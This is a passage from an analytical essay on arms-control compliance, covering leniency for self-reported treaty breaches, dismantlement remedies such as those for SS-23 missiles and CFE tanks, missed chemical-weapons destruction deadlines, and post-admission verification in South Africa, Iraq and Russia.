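Suppose again that a secret breach is worth 10 units and that the chance of detection is 50%. A violator that is caught loses the whole gain and receives a penalty of 20, so keeping quiet is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 20), or −5 on average. A violator that confesses also loses the whole gain but receives a smaller penalty. If that penalty is above zero but below 5, confessing is better than keeping quiet but worse than having obeyed the rule. A light penalty of 2, for example, therefore encourages admissions without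 encouraging breaches.

Economists Kaplow and Shavell made a general version of this argument in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They showed that a state loses almost no deterrence if the penalty for people who report themselves is slightly lower than the one they would otherwise expect.

The result depends on three conditions that often fail in arms control. The first is that the violator must lose its gain when it confesses. If it keeps knowledge worth 4 units that nobody can take back, a penalty of 2 still leaves it 2 units ahead. The penalty for confessing then has to exceed 4 to make the violation a net loss, and in this example it can go up to 7 before silence becomes the better choice.

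Leniency for confessing also works only if the penalty for being caught is severe. If the penalty after detection were 3 instead of 20, silence would be worth 3.5 units on average, and no discount would produce a confession. Russia's case is different because it could not have hidden its CFC factories for long and needed foreign money to close them, so help gave it a stronger reason to be honest than a reduced penalty would have.

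Finally, the reduction in penalty for confessing has to shrink as detection approaches. Otherwise a violator can keep its gain for years, confess the week before the inspectors arrive, and still get the full reduction. In the example, the violator that keeps its 4 units of knowledge would still confess at a 95% chance of detection if the penalty for confessing were 18. The other parties can therefore penalize late confessors much more than early ones and still get them to confess.

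A party that broke the rule by accident may not know that it did, and if an internal audit can only get it into trouble, it has a reason not to conduct one. This is a reason to treat a breach very lightly when the party found it itself, reported it promptly and did not profit from it. The leniency should cover only what the party discloses, so that admitting to one laboratory does not protect it if it hid another.

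In the invented case of the reprocessing plant, the government has earned little leniency for admitting that the plant exists, because satellite photographs had already shown the building. It could still earn some by disclosing what the photographs do not show, such as how much plutonium the plant has separated and whether there is a second plant.

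## Dismantlement: removing what the breach gained

When a breach has produced a plant, a weapon or a stockpile, the parties have to specify what must be removed. A general agreement to dismantle it is not enough, as was the case with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### Listing what the breach produced

Dismantlement starts with an inventory of what the breach gained. For the hypothetical reprocessing plant, this covers the building with its thick concrete cells, the equipment inside them, the plutonium already separated, the drawings and records, and what the staff have learned. The money saved on shipping is also a gain, but a small one compared with the plutonium.

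The parties then sort the items into forbidden, dual-use and harmless. The concrete cells and the plutonium are forbidden. The canteen and the access road are harmless, and demanding their demolition would add expense and humiliation without making anyone safer. The remote-controlled arms that handle radioactive material are dual-use, because a laboratory that makes medical isotopes also needs them. The parties argue mostly about dual-use items, and the best way to settle these arguments is to ask how much sooner the state could have a working plant if it kept the items.

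That requires an estimate of lead time. Suppose a state starting from nothing needs 12 months to design the plant and train its staff, 36 months to construct the building, 6 to install the equipment and 6 to test it, a total of 60 months. Manufacturing the equipment takes another 12 months, but factories can do that during construction.

| Remedy | What the state must do to get the plant back | Lead time |
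|---|---|---|
| Switch the plant off | Restart it | 1 month |
| Destroy the equipment, keep the building | Make, install and test new equipment | 24 months |
| Demolish the building, keep the equipment | Build, install and test | 48 months |
| Destroy both | Build (making equipment meanwhile), install and test | 48 months |

Once the building is gone, destroying the equipment adds nothing, because the state could replace it before finishing a new building. That is probably why the Americans were willing to let the Soviets salvage the radar's electronics. If the equipment took five years to make, it would be the thing to destroy.

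Even the strictest remedy in the table leaves the state 12 months ahead of where it began, because the state keeps the design and the trained staff, which nobody can demolish. Deleting an AI model raises a similar difficulty, since a copy may survive. The other parties can accept that gain or offset it by restricting something the treaty used to allow. For example, they could limit how much spent fuel the state keeps at home, so that a rebuilt plant would have little to process.

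How much lead time is enough depends on the standard. The American tests of 1988 required all the time that the treaty's negotiators had counted on. A looser standard requires only enough time for the other parties to notice and react. If that takes them a year, 24 months is sufficient and the building can stay. Podvig and Woolf describe a similar standard in the design of American and Soviet inspections, which were meant to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. They also doubt that the Krasnoyarsk radar was militarily significant, and think the United States needed no particular measures to deny Moscow its benefit. Under the looser standard, some of the offers that Washington refused would probably have been enough.

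None of these figures covers the plutonium. If the plant has already separated enough for a bomb, the state can build one even if the plant is dismantled, so the plutonium should be removed first.

### Choosing a method

| Method | In its favour | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Gives the longest lead time | Can be slow, expensive and dangerous |
| Disabling | Takes days, and the parties can undo it if the accusation proves wrong | The owner can undo it too |
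| Conversion | Saves jobs and part of the investment, so the owner resists less | The change may be too shallow to matter |
| Removal abroad | Quickly puts material out of the owner's reach | Needs a willing and trustworthy recipient, and misses whatever the owner hides |
| Offsetting cuts | Lets the owner keep the disputed items, and its legal argument, by giving up others | The owner gives up its worst equipment |

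Disabling is most useful as a stopgap in the first days of a dispute. After that it can do little, as North Korea showed. In June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. Reprocessing spent fuel did not depend on the tower, and in April 2009 North Korea announced that it was doing so again.

Moving material abroad makes sense when it is dangerous to leave in place. Ships carried Syria's declared chemical weapons out of the country in 2014, during a civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty banning these weapons, later reported new information that the former Syrian government had withheld the extent of its programme (OPCW, 2026). In November 2025 and January 2026, its teams visited eight locations Syria had never declared. Destroying the weapons inside Syria would have missed these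 locations too, because any method of dismantlement covers only what is in the inventory.

### The SS-23: banned missiles in other hands

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-23. In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had finished destroying its SS-23s. Five months later, East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own, as the American congressman Hyde (1990) recounted in *The SS-23 Issue*. The United States inquired and learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives a total of 72 missiles, 24 for each of the three countries.

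Moscow admitted the transfers but denied any breach. It said it had handed the missiles over before it signed the treaty, and that the three recipients were not parties to it. American officials thought this explanation was probably accurate but unsatisfactory, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. "Why didn't they come back to us on this earlier," a senior official asked the newspaper. The officials accused the Soviets of bad faith. During the negotiations, Moscow had objected loudly to some 70 American-made Pershing missiles that belonged to West Germany, and West Germany had promised to destroy them to save the treaty.

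The Pershing dispute is good evidence that Soviet negotiators understood why missiles in an ally's hands mattered, but not that they knew about the SS-23s, since the Soviet military could have hidden the transfers from them. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990) raised the suspicion that Moscow was keeping open the option of deploying such missiles with its allies. It also pointed out that nobody could prove when the transfers happened. The date mattered because a transfer after the signing would have been an outright violation.

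The United States wanted the missiles destroyed however these questions were settled, but it had to ask governments that had not broken any promise. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs. In 1997 Bulgaria still had fewer than ten, as did Slovakia, which had inherited part of Czechoslovakia's share. That July, both countries turned down a low-level American request to destroy them, citing the cost, the environment and their own security, although Washington offered to help with the work.

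By then all the holders had destroyed the connecting sections that allowed the missiles to carry nuclear warheads, which was what the Americans cared about most. This order was sensible because it dealt with the worst use of the missiles years before the owners agreed to give up the rest. Washington had also found a better argument for eliminating the missiles than the INF Treaty. Bulgaria and Slovakia had promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States was asking several countries to eliminate missiles of that kind. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, governments in the region destroyed their nationally held missiles between 1991 and 2002, each by its own decision.

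Removing a few dozen missiles took about twelve years from the disclosure. The delay did little harm, mainly because Moscow lost the use of the missiles almost at once. The countries holding them left the Soviet alliance, which dissolved in 1991. If the alliance had survived, missiles in East German hands would have been a much more serious gain for Moscow, and the treaty gave Washington no clear right to have them removed.

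### Tanks behind the Urals

In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty. It limited the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and required the parties to destroy or convert any above the limits. Two disputes about Soviet equipment began almost immediately.

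One was about equipment that the Soviet Union had moved out of the treaty's area before the signing. In 1989 and 1990 it moved more than 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The British government told Parliament that the stockpile was "not illegal under the treaty" but potentially threatening (Hansard, 1991). The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, which reproduces a US Senate report, attributes the move partly to cuts the Soviet Union was already making, partly to its withdrawal from Eastern Europe, and to a wish within the defence establishment to avoid destroying the weapons.

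NATO could have prevented the move. It had considered proposing a freeze on weapon levels when the talks began, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, but a freeze would have kept Soviet forces in Eastern Europe as pressure grew for them to leave. NATO members also wanted to pass on their own older weapons. Since 1988 the United States had taken some 1,370 tanks out of Europe to supply Egypt, Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and its own forces in the Gulf. The INF Treaty had missed the SS-23s in much the same way, because they changed hands before it was signed. Negotiators can prevent this by counting each side's weapons from the day the talks open, but that would also block some withdrawals they would welcome.

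The other dispute was about equipment still in Europe. The Soviet Union left more than 6,000 items out of its first declaration, saying the treaty did not cover equipment belonging to naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces and certain other organisations. It partly corrected the declaration in February 1991 but still excluded almost 5,500 items. The other 21 signatories rejected its reading of the treaty, and many suspended ratification. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, the Soviet General Staff strongly opposed counting these weapons.

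The parties settled both disputes in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American commentary, explains that any solution had to let both Washington and Moscow keep their interpretations of the treaty. Under the Soviet government's legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the naval infantry and coastal defence units kept their weapons, up to a ceiling. In exchange, the Soviet Union promised to reduce its other forces by the same number, 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns. This would leave the same total in Europe as if Moscow had accepted the Western reading. A British minister said that the Soviet Union would now comply "in practice" (Hansard, 1991).

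The statement also closed the loophole for the future. Any land-based equipment in the treaty's categories would count, whichever organisation owned it, apart from listed exceptions that included the 1,701 armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

A remedy can shrink considerably in drafting. The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert only half of its 933 extra tanks in Europe, rounded up to 467. It could move the rest east and destroy an equal number of other tanks there. For 753 of the armoured vehicles, workers only removed the seats along one side and welded in ammunition racks, after which the vehicles no longer counted. The converted vehicles could carry fewer soldiers, but a workshop could presumably put the seats back easily.

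Moscow made a separate, weaker pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of the equipment already behind the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. The pledge was politically but not legally binding, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

| | Moved east | Pledged for destruction or conversion | Done by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,400 | 6,000 | 1,264 |
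| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 1,500 | 685 |
| Artillery pieces | 25,000 | 7,000 | 3,453 |

Many of the remaining weapons had gone to units in the east or into use as spares. In the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow promised not to store the others in sets for military formations. It would store tanks, guns and armoured vehicles in separate places and tell the other parties where. Under this safeguard, an army that wanted to bring a division's equipment back to Europe would first have to collect it from several depots, which takes time and is hard to hide.

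Russia, which took over the pledge, was slow to carry it out. By the deadline it had completed 37% of the total and only 21% of the tanks, based on figures in Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Misses Another CFE Deadline*. Six weeks earlier a Russian general, Dmitri Kharchenko, had told the other parties that Russia could not afford to finish, and asked for three more years. According to Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, he added that the equipment was no threat because weather and neglect had ruined it. This was probably true of much of it, which illustrates the weakness of offsetting cuts. The pledge let Moscow choose any weapons east of the Urals, including rusty ones.

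In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new Russian declaration with a deadline of 2000. In return they got better evidence of destruction, but the Russian text also included a phrase about "the availability of financial resources". In Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference* (1997), the parties recorded that this phrase did not affect other arms control obligations, evidently to prevent Russia from using it elsewhere. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia reached the total of 14,500 items while it still owed 2,300 tanks. Russia had presumably made up the number with other weapons. It fulfilled the pledge seven and a half years late, when it finished destroying the tanks in June 2003. The United States and its allies confirmed the destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

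### The chemical weapons deadline of 2012

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its original parties ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They could extend this by at most five years, so the final deadline was 29 April 2012. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Both governments acknowledged in advance that they would be late. The United States did so as early as 2006, in its request for the extension.

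The convention already required destruction, so the parties only had to decide what to do about the delay and whether to believe the reasons for it. Iran accused the United States of missing the deadline deliberately and planning to keep a stockpile. In *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*, the American ambassador called the charge "patently false". Most governments blamed technical and economic problems, according to CBW Events, a publication that follows chemical and biological weapons. Burning nerve agent safely is slow, and the convention requires states to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment.

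The available evidence favoured the majority. By the end of 2011, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 90% of the most dangerous American weapons and 60% of the Russian ones. These percentages alone are weak evidence, because the United States still had roughly 3,000 tonnes, enough for a war. But it had declared the stock and was destroying it under international inspection, so it was unlikely to be building a secret reserve. It had also announced the delay six years in advance, although it could have kept quiet.

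On 1 December 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1 for a set of measures, with Iran against. According to OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), any state that missed the deadline had to:

- finish in the shortest time possible, at its own expense
- submit a plan with a completion date and the amounts it would destroy each year
- report on progress at every regular session of the organisation's Executive Council, and each year to all the parties
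- invite delegations to visit its destruction plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

In the decision, the parties said that the delay had nothing to do with the states' commitment to the convention, and they did not call the missed deadline a breach. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) compares this approach to procedures in environmental treaties that bring a country back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing, such as the one the parties to the Montreal Protocol used with Russia. Nobody had proposed such a procedure when governments drafted the chemical weapons convention, so its parties improvised one.

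Iran had wanted the decision to recognise the non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a short and definite time limit and call a special conference. It had a good legal case on the first point, since the convention allowed no further extension. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme. In the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, he said the parties had shown that a missed deadline would be noticed, but had little desire to punish anyone.

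Russia gave December 2015 as its completion date and the United States gave September 2023. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, almost two years late, according to OPCW (2017). The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty's deadline but twelve weeks before the date it had given. Libya, the third country in the decision, had lost time to a broken heating unit, a civil war and a UN embargo that delayed the spare part. Its declared stock had also been destroyed by July 2023, when OPCW (2023) confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide, a total of 72,304 tonnes.

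A more definite deadline would probably not have made the incinerators work faster. But the regular reports made it obvious when Russia fell behind schedule, and the destruction of the American stockpile eventually disproved the accusation that Washington meant to keep it.

Destroying its declared weapons did not remove Russia's ability to make or use more. In 2018, the year after Russia finished, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent, and in 2020 a poison of the same class nearly killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW confirmed the agent in both cases, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants firmer action against Russia. The US State Department concluded that Russia retains an undeclared chemical weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance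 Concerns*. An assassination takes very little nerve agent, so even a state that had honestly destroyed 40,000 tonnes could quickly make enough for one.

### What had to be settled first

| Case | What the remedy removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| SS-23 missiles | The nuclear connecting sections, then the missiles | No missiles, but no finding on Soviet good faith |
| Soviet naval and coastal equipment | An equal number of weapons from other units | The disputed weapons themselves, under a ceiling |
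| Equipment east of the Urals | About a quarter of what had moved | The rest, in eastern units, in use as spares or in separate stores |
| Chemical weapons | Every declared weapon | Knowledge, and anything undeclared |

In the missile and tank cases, the parties could agree on a remedy without first settling intent. A missile is equally dangerous whether its owner acquired it in bad faith or through a legal technicality, and the parties could calculate an offsetting cut of 933 tanks without establishing why the Soviet navy needed tanks.

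Intent mattered more when a party asked for extra time. An extension helps a government that is trying to comply, but it also rewards one that is stalling. Before the parties gave the United States until 2023, they had to believe it was really destroying its weapons, and they wrote that belief into the decision. Intent mattered less with Russia's tanks, because equipment rusting in the open was losing its value anyway.

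## Verification and reassurance after an admission

After an admission, the other parties need to check whether the items the violator declared are gone, which inspectors call correctness, and whether the violator declared everything, which they call completeness. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations among former IAEA inspectors, one of them recalls a long debate in the early 1990s in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's head, over whether a correct declaration was also a complete one. The group decided to treat the two as separate questions.

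For the invented reprocessing plant, checking correctness means inspecting the demolished building and weighing the surrendered plutonium. Checking completeness means looking for a second plant. Inspectors can finish the inspection and weighing, but they can never be quite sure that there is no second plant. The other parties therefore also need reassurance, which comes from acts that a government with something to hide would avoid.

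### Sampling a declared list

Suppose a state declares 1,000 workshops that once made forbidden parts and says it has cleared them all. Inspectors cannot visit every one, so they choose some at random. If a fraction *f* of the workshops still break the rule and the inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one offender is about

**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If a fraction f of the workshops offend, a random inspection finds no offender with probability 1 − f, and *n* inspections all find none with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5% of the workshops offend, 59 inspections all find none with probability 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so they give 95% confidence of finding at least one offender. The total number of workshops hardly matters as long as it is large.

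| Share of sites that offend | Random inspections needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A violator that keeps only one offending workshop out of 1,000 is much less likely to be caught, since 59 inspections would find it about 6% of the time. The formula also assumes that the state cannot predict which workshops will be inspected or clean them up beforehand, and that inspectors recognise an offending workshop when they see one. If they recognise only half of the offending workshops, 59 inspections give 78% confidence, and they need 119 to reach 95% again.

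The formula does not help with undeclared sites. Inspectors draw their sample from the list, so they would never select an unlisted workshop, even if they visited all 1,000 on the list. A state that moved its forbidden work to a secret site would pass every inspection, as an honest state would. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so clean results are no evidence about secret sites.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older inspection system, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, and Baker knows of no major failure in states that have accepted it.

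### Looking for what nobody declared

Inspectors can find an undeclared site by following a tip. The IAEA has no spies, so it relies on governments to pass on what their satellites and agents have seen. Ifft suggests that governments could pass on tips more often without revealing how they know, though he admits that inspectors will find such tips less credible.

Inspectors can also check whether the state's account adds up. Suppose the reactors in the invented case have discharged 100 tonnes of spent fuel. The shared plant abroad received 60 tonnes and 25 are in storage, so 15 must have gone through the illegal plant. Spent fuel from a power reactor is roughly 1% plutonium, so the plant should have separated about 150 kilograms. If the government hands over 120, inspectors know to ask about the other 30, even if they have no idea where it is. The method has limits, because a 5% error in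 the estimate would be 7.5 kilograms, close to the 8 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

Inspectors cannot account for biological weapons by balancing a fixed quantity, because anyone with a vial of anthrax and a fermenter can grow more. They have to rely much more on documents, buildings and what people tell them.

### South Africa: six bombs and 15 years of records

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had built six complete bombs and parts of a seventh, and took them apart before joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The treaty did not oblige new members to describe past weapons work, so de Klerk was disclosing a programme rather than admitting a breach. Inspectors still had the same two things to check as after an admitted breach.

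Suspicion of South Africa had some basis. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the country's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1991, did not mention the weapons. Inspectors had already noticed that South Africa held more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain, and their team leader later said that the agency would have had to raise the matter if the government had not. De Klerk had also ordered officials on 17 March to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before the speech.

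South Africa made up for this by inviting the inspectors to any place connected with the programme, at any time, and letting them visit sites it had not listed. It also let them interview staff and gave them thousands of operating records from the pilot plant that had enriched the uranium.

To check whether South Africa had kept back any bomb material, the inspectors had to work out how much the enrichment plant could ever have made. They could do this because its operators had kept about 15 years of records, although their own rules apparently did not require it. The inspectors used hand calculators to reconstruct the plant's history from these records. South Africa let them take samples of the records abroad, where the FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink to check for recent forgery. In 1992 the inspectors' figures for the uranium-235 that had gone into the plant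 did not match those for what had come out. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that four more visits had reduced the gap to the normal uncertainty in such old records. The inspectors found it reasonable to conclude that South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced.

Correctness was easier to check, because South Africa had kept parts of the bombs and a log book for each one, and the inspectors could match the numbers on the parts with those in the books. In July 1993 they watched workers fill two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and reinforced concrete. The two sides had agreed that a shaft was useless once reopening it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one, which is close to the rule Burns had suggested for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

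Some gaps remained. Officials had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices because they considered it ordinary metal. Nobody had documented how the first bomb was dismantled. The figures for a second, larger enrichment plant still did not balance in September 1993, but that plant made only low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb, so the inspectors had left it until later.

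The IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that it had verified the dismantlement of South Africa's nuclear weapons, according to South African History Online. A full judgment on completeness took until 2010, 17 years after the speech. The agency's statement for that year was the first to list South Africa among the states where it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA's work covered only nuclear weapons, and no international body verified the end of South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes.

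### Iraq: weapons destroyed without witnesses

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to have them destroyed under international supervision. Iraq declared and surrendered some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed many others without inspectors present, and kept or produced few documents to prove the destruction. It told the UN that it had never had a biological weapons programme.

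Iraq changed its account in stages. In 1992 it admitted that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical weapons. The inspectors then found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons, but still denied filling any weapons with them. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

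Iraq now said that it had destroyed all of this in 1991. Inspectors could dig up the remains of bombs and warheads and count them. But Iraq said it had treated the liquid agents with chemicals and poured them into the ground, and nobody could measure how much had soaked into the soil years before. The inspectors also did not know how much Iraq had made, so even a reliable figure for what it had destroyed would not have shown whether any was left.

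Koch and colleagues found that the head of the UN commission inspecting Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles stressed Iraq's failure to comply, while the head of the IAEA, which inspected its nuclear program, stressed Iraq's compliance. Koch and colleagues could not tell whether the two men had different standards or whether Iraq had been more open about its nuclear work after Kamel left. A third explanation is that uranium is easier to account for than bacteria.

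The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes that Koch and colleagues judge counterproductive. New inspectors arrived in late 2002. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, recorded that members of the Security Council by then disagreed about what evidence or behaviour by Iraq would justify an attack. The United States had promised to give the inspectors incriminating information but did not. Ifft thought it had either withheld some of the information or never had it.

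The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological ones at about the same time. Iraq had therefore been telling the truth since 1995 when it said the weapons were gone, but it could not prove it. Ifft warned that parties who insist on proof that nothing remains will never resolve a compliance dispute. Koch and colleagues observe that full information about Iraq came only through a war that did enormous harm.

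South Africa had also destroyed its weapons without inspectors present, and had burned or shredded documents, so unsupervised destruction does not by itself explain Iraq's failure to reassure inspectors. South Africa still had the enriched uranium from its bombs, the production records and some of the parts, and its account stayed consistent after 1993. Iraq had little physical evidence of its biological agents and had already given several false accounts, so inspectors had good reason to doubt its final one.

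### Russia: the military sites stayed closed

The dispute over the Soviet biological weapons programme is the only one of the three still open. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1975. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected and described a large secret programme. He had directed a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed and produced biological weapons. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited them to inspect.

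*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is an account by a British microbiologist who was the only person to take part in all the visits. In January 1991 a joint team went to four institutes. Negotiations over the details had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The hosts kept the team out of the plague laboratories at one institute, citing quarantine rules, and said that milling machines at another were for grinding salt. Technicians at a third admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

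Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, acknowledged the Soviet programme in April 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. It noted that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities. Russia promised information about the dismantling and offered visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. The Americans and British accepted visits in return.

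The teams went to four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At three, they saw signs of work since 1975 that had little to do with medicine, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. The Russians defined each site by its legal owner, so when another suspect organisation shared the grounds, the visitors could inspect it only if they gave up a visit somewhere else. Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The Western observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics watched, and the academics then reported that nothing improper was going on.

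Russia never opened its military laboratories. According to Kelly, Biopreparat was peripheral to the programme and passed its technology to the military, so the inspectors had been looking mainly at the less important part. In April 1994 the United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia's account, given that October, fell far short of what the two countries expected.

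The Western governments also lost interest. They had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed, and when Russia's foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state about the matter in April 1996, he got no answer. Kelly thought the process had still been worthwhile. It confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites the teams visited and led to the destruction of some equipment, but it never established whether Russia had stopped.

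Kelly had also been an inspector in Iraq and saw a parallel. Both governments had denied everything until a defector exposed them, and then admitted only part of it. In 2002 he wrote that it was "remotely possible" that both had really ended their programmes. This turned out to be more or less true of Iraq. A government may also obstruct inspectors out of pride, to protect other secrets or to keep a neighbour unsure whether it has weapons, so obstruction is weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it seems.

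### Where the Russian question stands now

The American position has hardened since the 1990s. The US State Department (2025) concluded that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It said that Russia had never provided evidence that it dismantled the Soviet programme, had made it a crime to disclose information about it, and was renovating a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad that had once worked on weapons. The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024.

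The public evidence supports some of these charges better than others. Every year the parties to the convention exchange information about their biological research, and Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its defensive work. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the commander at Sergiyev Posad has described his site as the backbone of the country's biological defences, which is hard to reconcile with those reports. This suggests that Russia's declarations are incomplete, but it does not show that the institute is making weapons, since the convention allows defensive research. The State Department published little of its evidence for an active offensive programme.

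Russia has responded with charges of its own. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of its Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no supporting documents, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports Moscow's later complaint that Washington and Kyiv have not answered its questions about laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate them.

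The convention has no inspectors to settle either set of accusations. More than thirty years after Yeltsin's admission, Russia has not given a full account of the Soviet programme, and nobody outside the country has checked the military sites.

### Which concessions are worth believing

Inspectors could not prove that Iraq had nothing left, and they cannot prove it about any state. The other parties therefore have to judge whether the violator is still hiding something, and its behaviour after the admission is often their best evidence.

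The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states come to trust each other, especially at the end of the Cold War. He describes a trustworthy state as one that wants to cooperate as long as the other side does, and an untrustworthy state as one that would rather take advantage. Both will say they want to cooperate. A concession distinguishes them only if a trustworthy state would make it and an untrustworthy one would not, because it would give up too much. Kydd called such concessions costly signals and thought that Gorbachev's arms cuts and troop withdrawals in the late 1980s worked this way. By the same reasoning, a concession made after a breach is reassuring only if a party planning another breach would refuse to make it.

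Suppose the government in the invented case would gain 10 units if the others trusted it again and lifted their sanctions. It may have stopped reprocessing, or it may have a second, secret plant worth 15 units to it.

| Concession | Cost if it has stopped | Cost if it has a secret plant | Who would agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Demolish the known plant | 6 | 6 | Both |
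| Let inspectors go anywhere | 4 | 19, including the loss of the secret plant | Only the government that has stopped |

An honest government loses more by demolishing the known plant than by making any other concession, but a dishonest government would lose just as much, so demolition is not evidence about whether a second plant exists. A concession is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest government would lose more by making it than an honest one would. If the secret plant were worth only 5 units, the dishonest government would let the inspectors in too. Agreeing to inspections would then no longer distinguish the two governments, but the inspectors would presumably find the plant.

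By this test, the usual offers rank as follows, from the most informative to the least:

1. **Irreversible cuts** in what the party would need for another breach. These are the strongest signal because they remove the capability as well as showing good faith. They lose most of their value if the party has a spare, or if it gives up only what it no longer wants, like the rusting Soviet tanks behind the Urals.
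2. **Added inspections**, if the inspectors choose where to go. A party with a secret site risks exposure every time. Extra visits to declared sites are worth much less, and the offer of 1992 was weak because it left out the military laboratories.
3. **Records.** Original production records commit a party to a detailed story that inspectors can test against the physical evidence. A selection of documents, or a summary that somebody wrote afterwards, is much easier to fake.
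4. **Personnel changes.** Dismissing the people responsible costs a party something if it would need them again, but it can usually find replacements or move them to another institute. Kelly was more struck by the lack of changes in Russia, where many of the directors who had run the illegal work kept their jobs.
5. **Apologies.** Almost any government can afford one. The law of state responsibility may require an apology, but that does not make it informative.

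Irreversible cuts are a better signal than inspections if the other parties fear that a party will rebuild, but inspections are better if they fear that it has hidden something. South Africa offered both.

A concession also has to be visible. Iraq made very deep cuts to its weapons in 1991, which would have been an excellent signal if inspectors had been present. Because it made them in secret, it got no credit. The other parties have to ask whether the admitting party would have made the same change anyway. Some Russian institutes turned to civilian work in the 1990s, but Kelly thought they did so because they needed the money.

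### Protecting secrets during inspections

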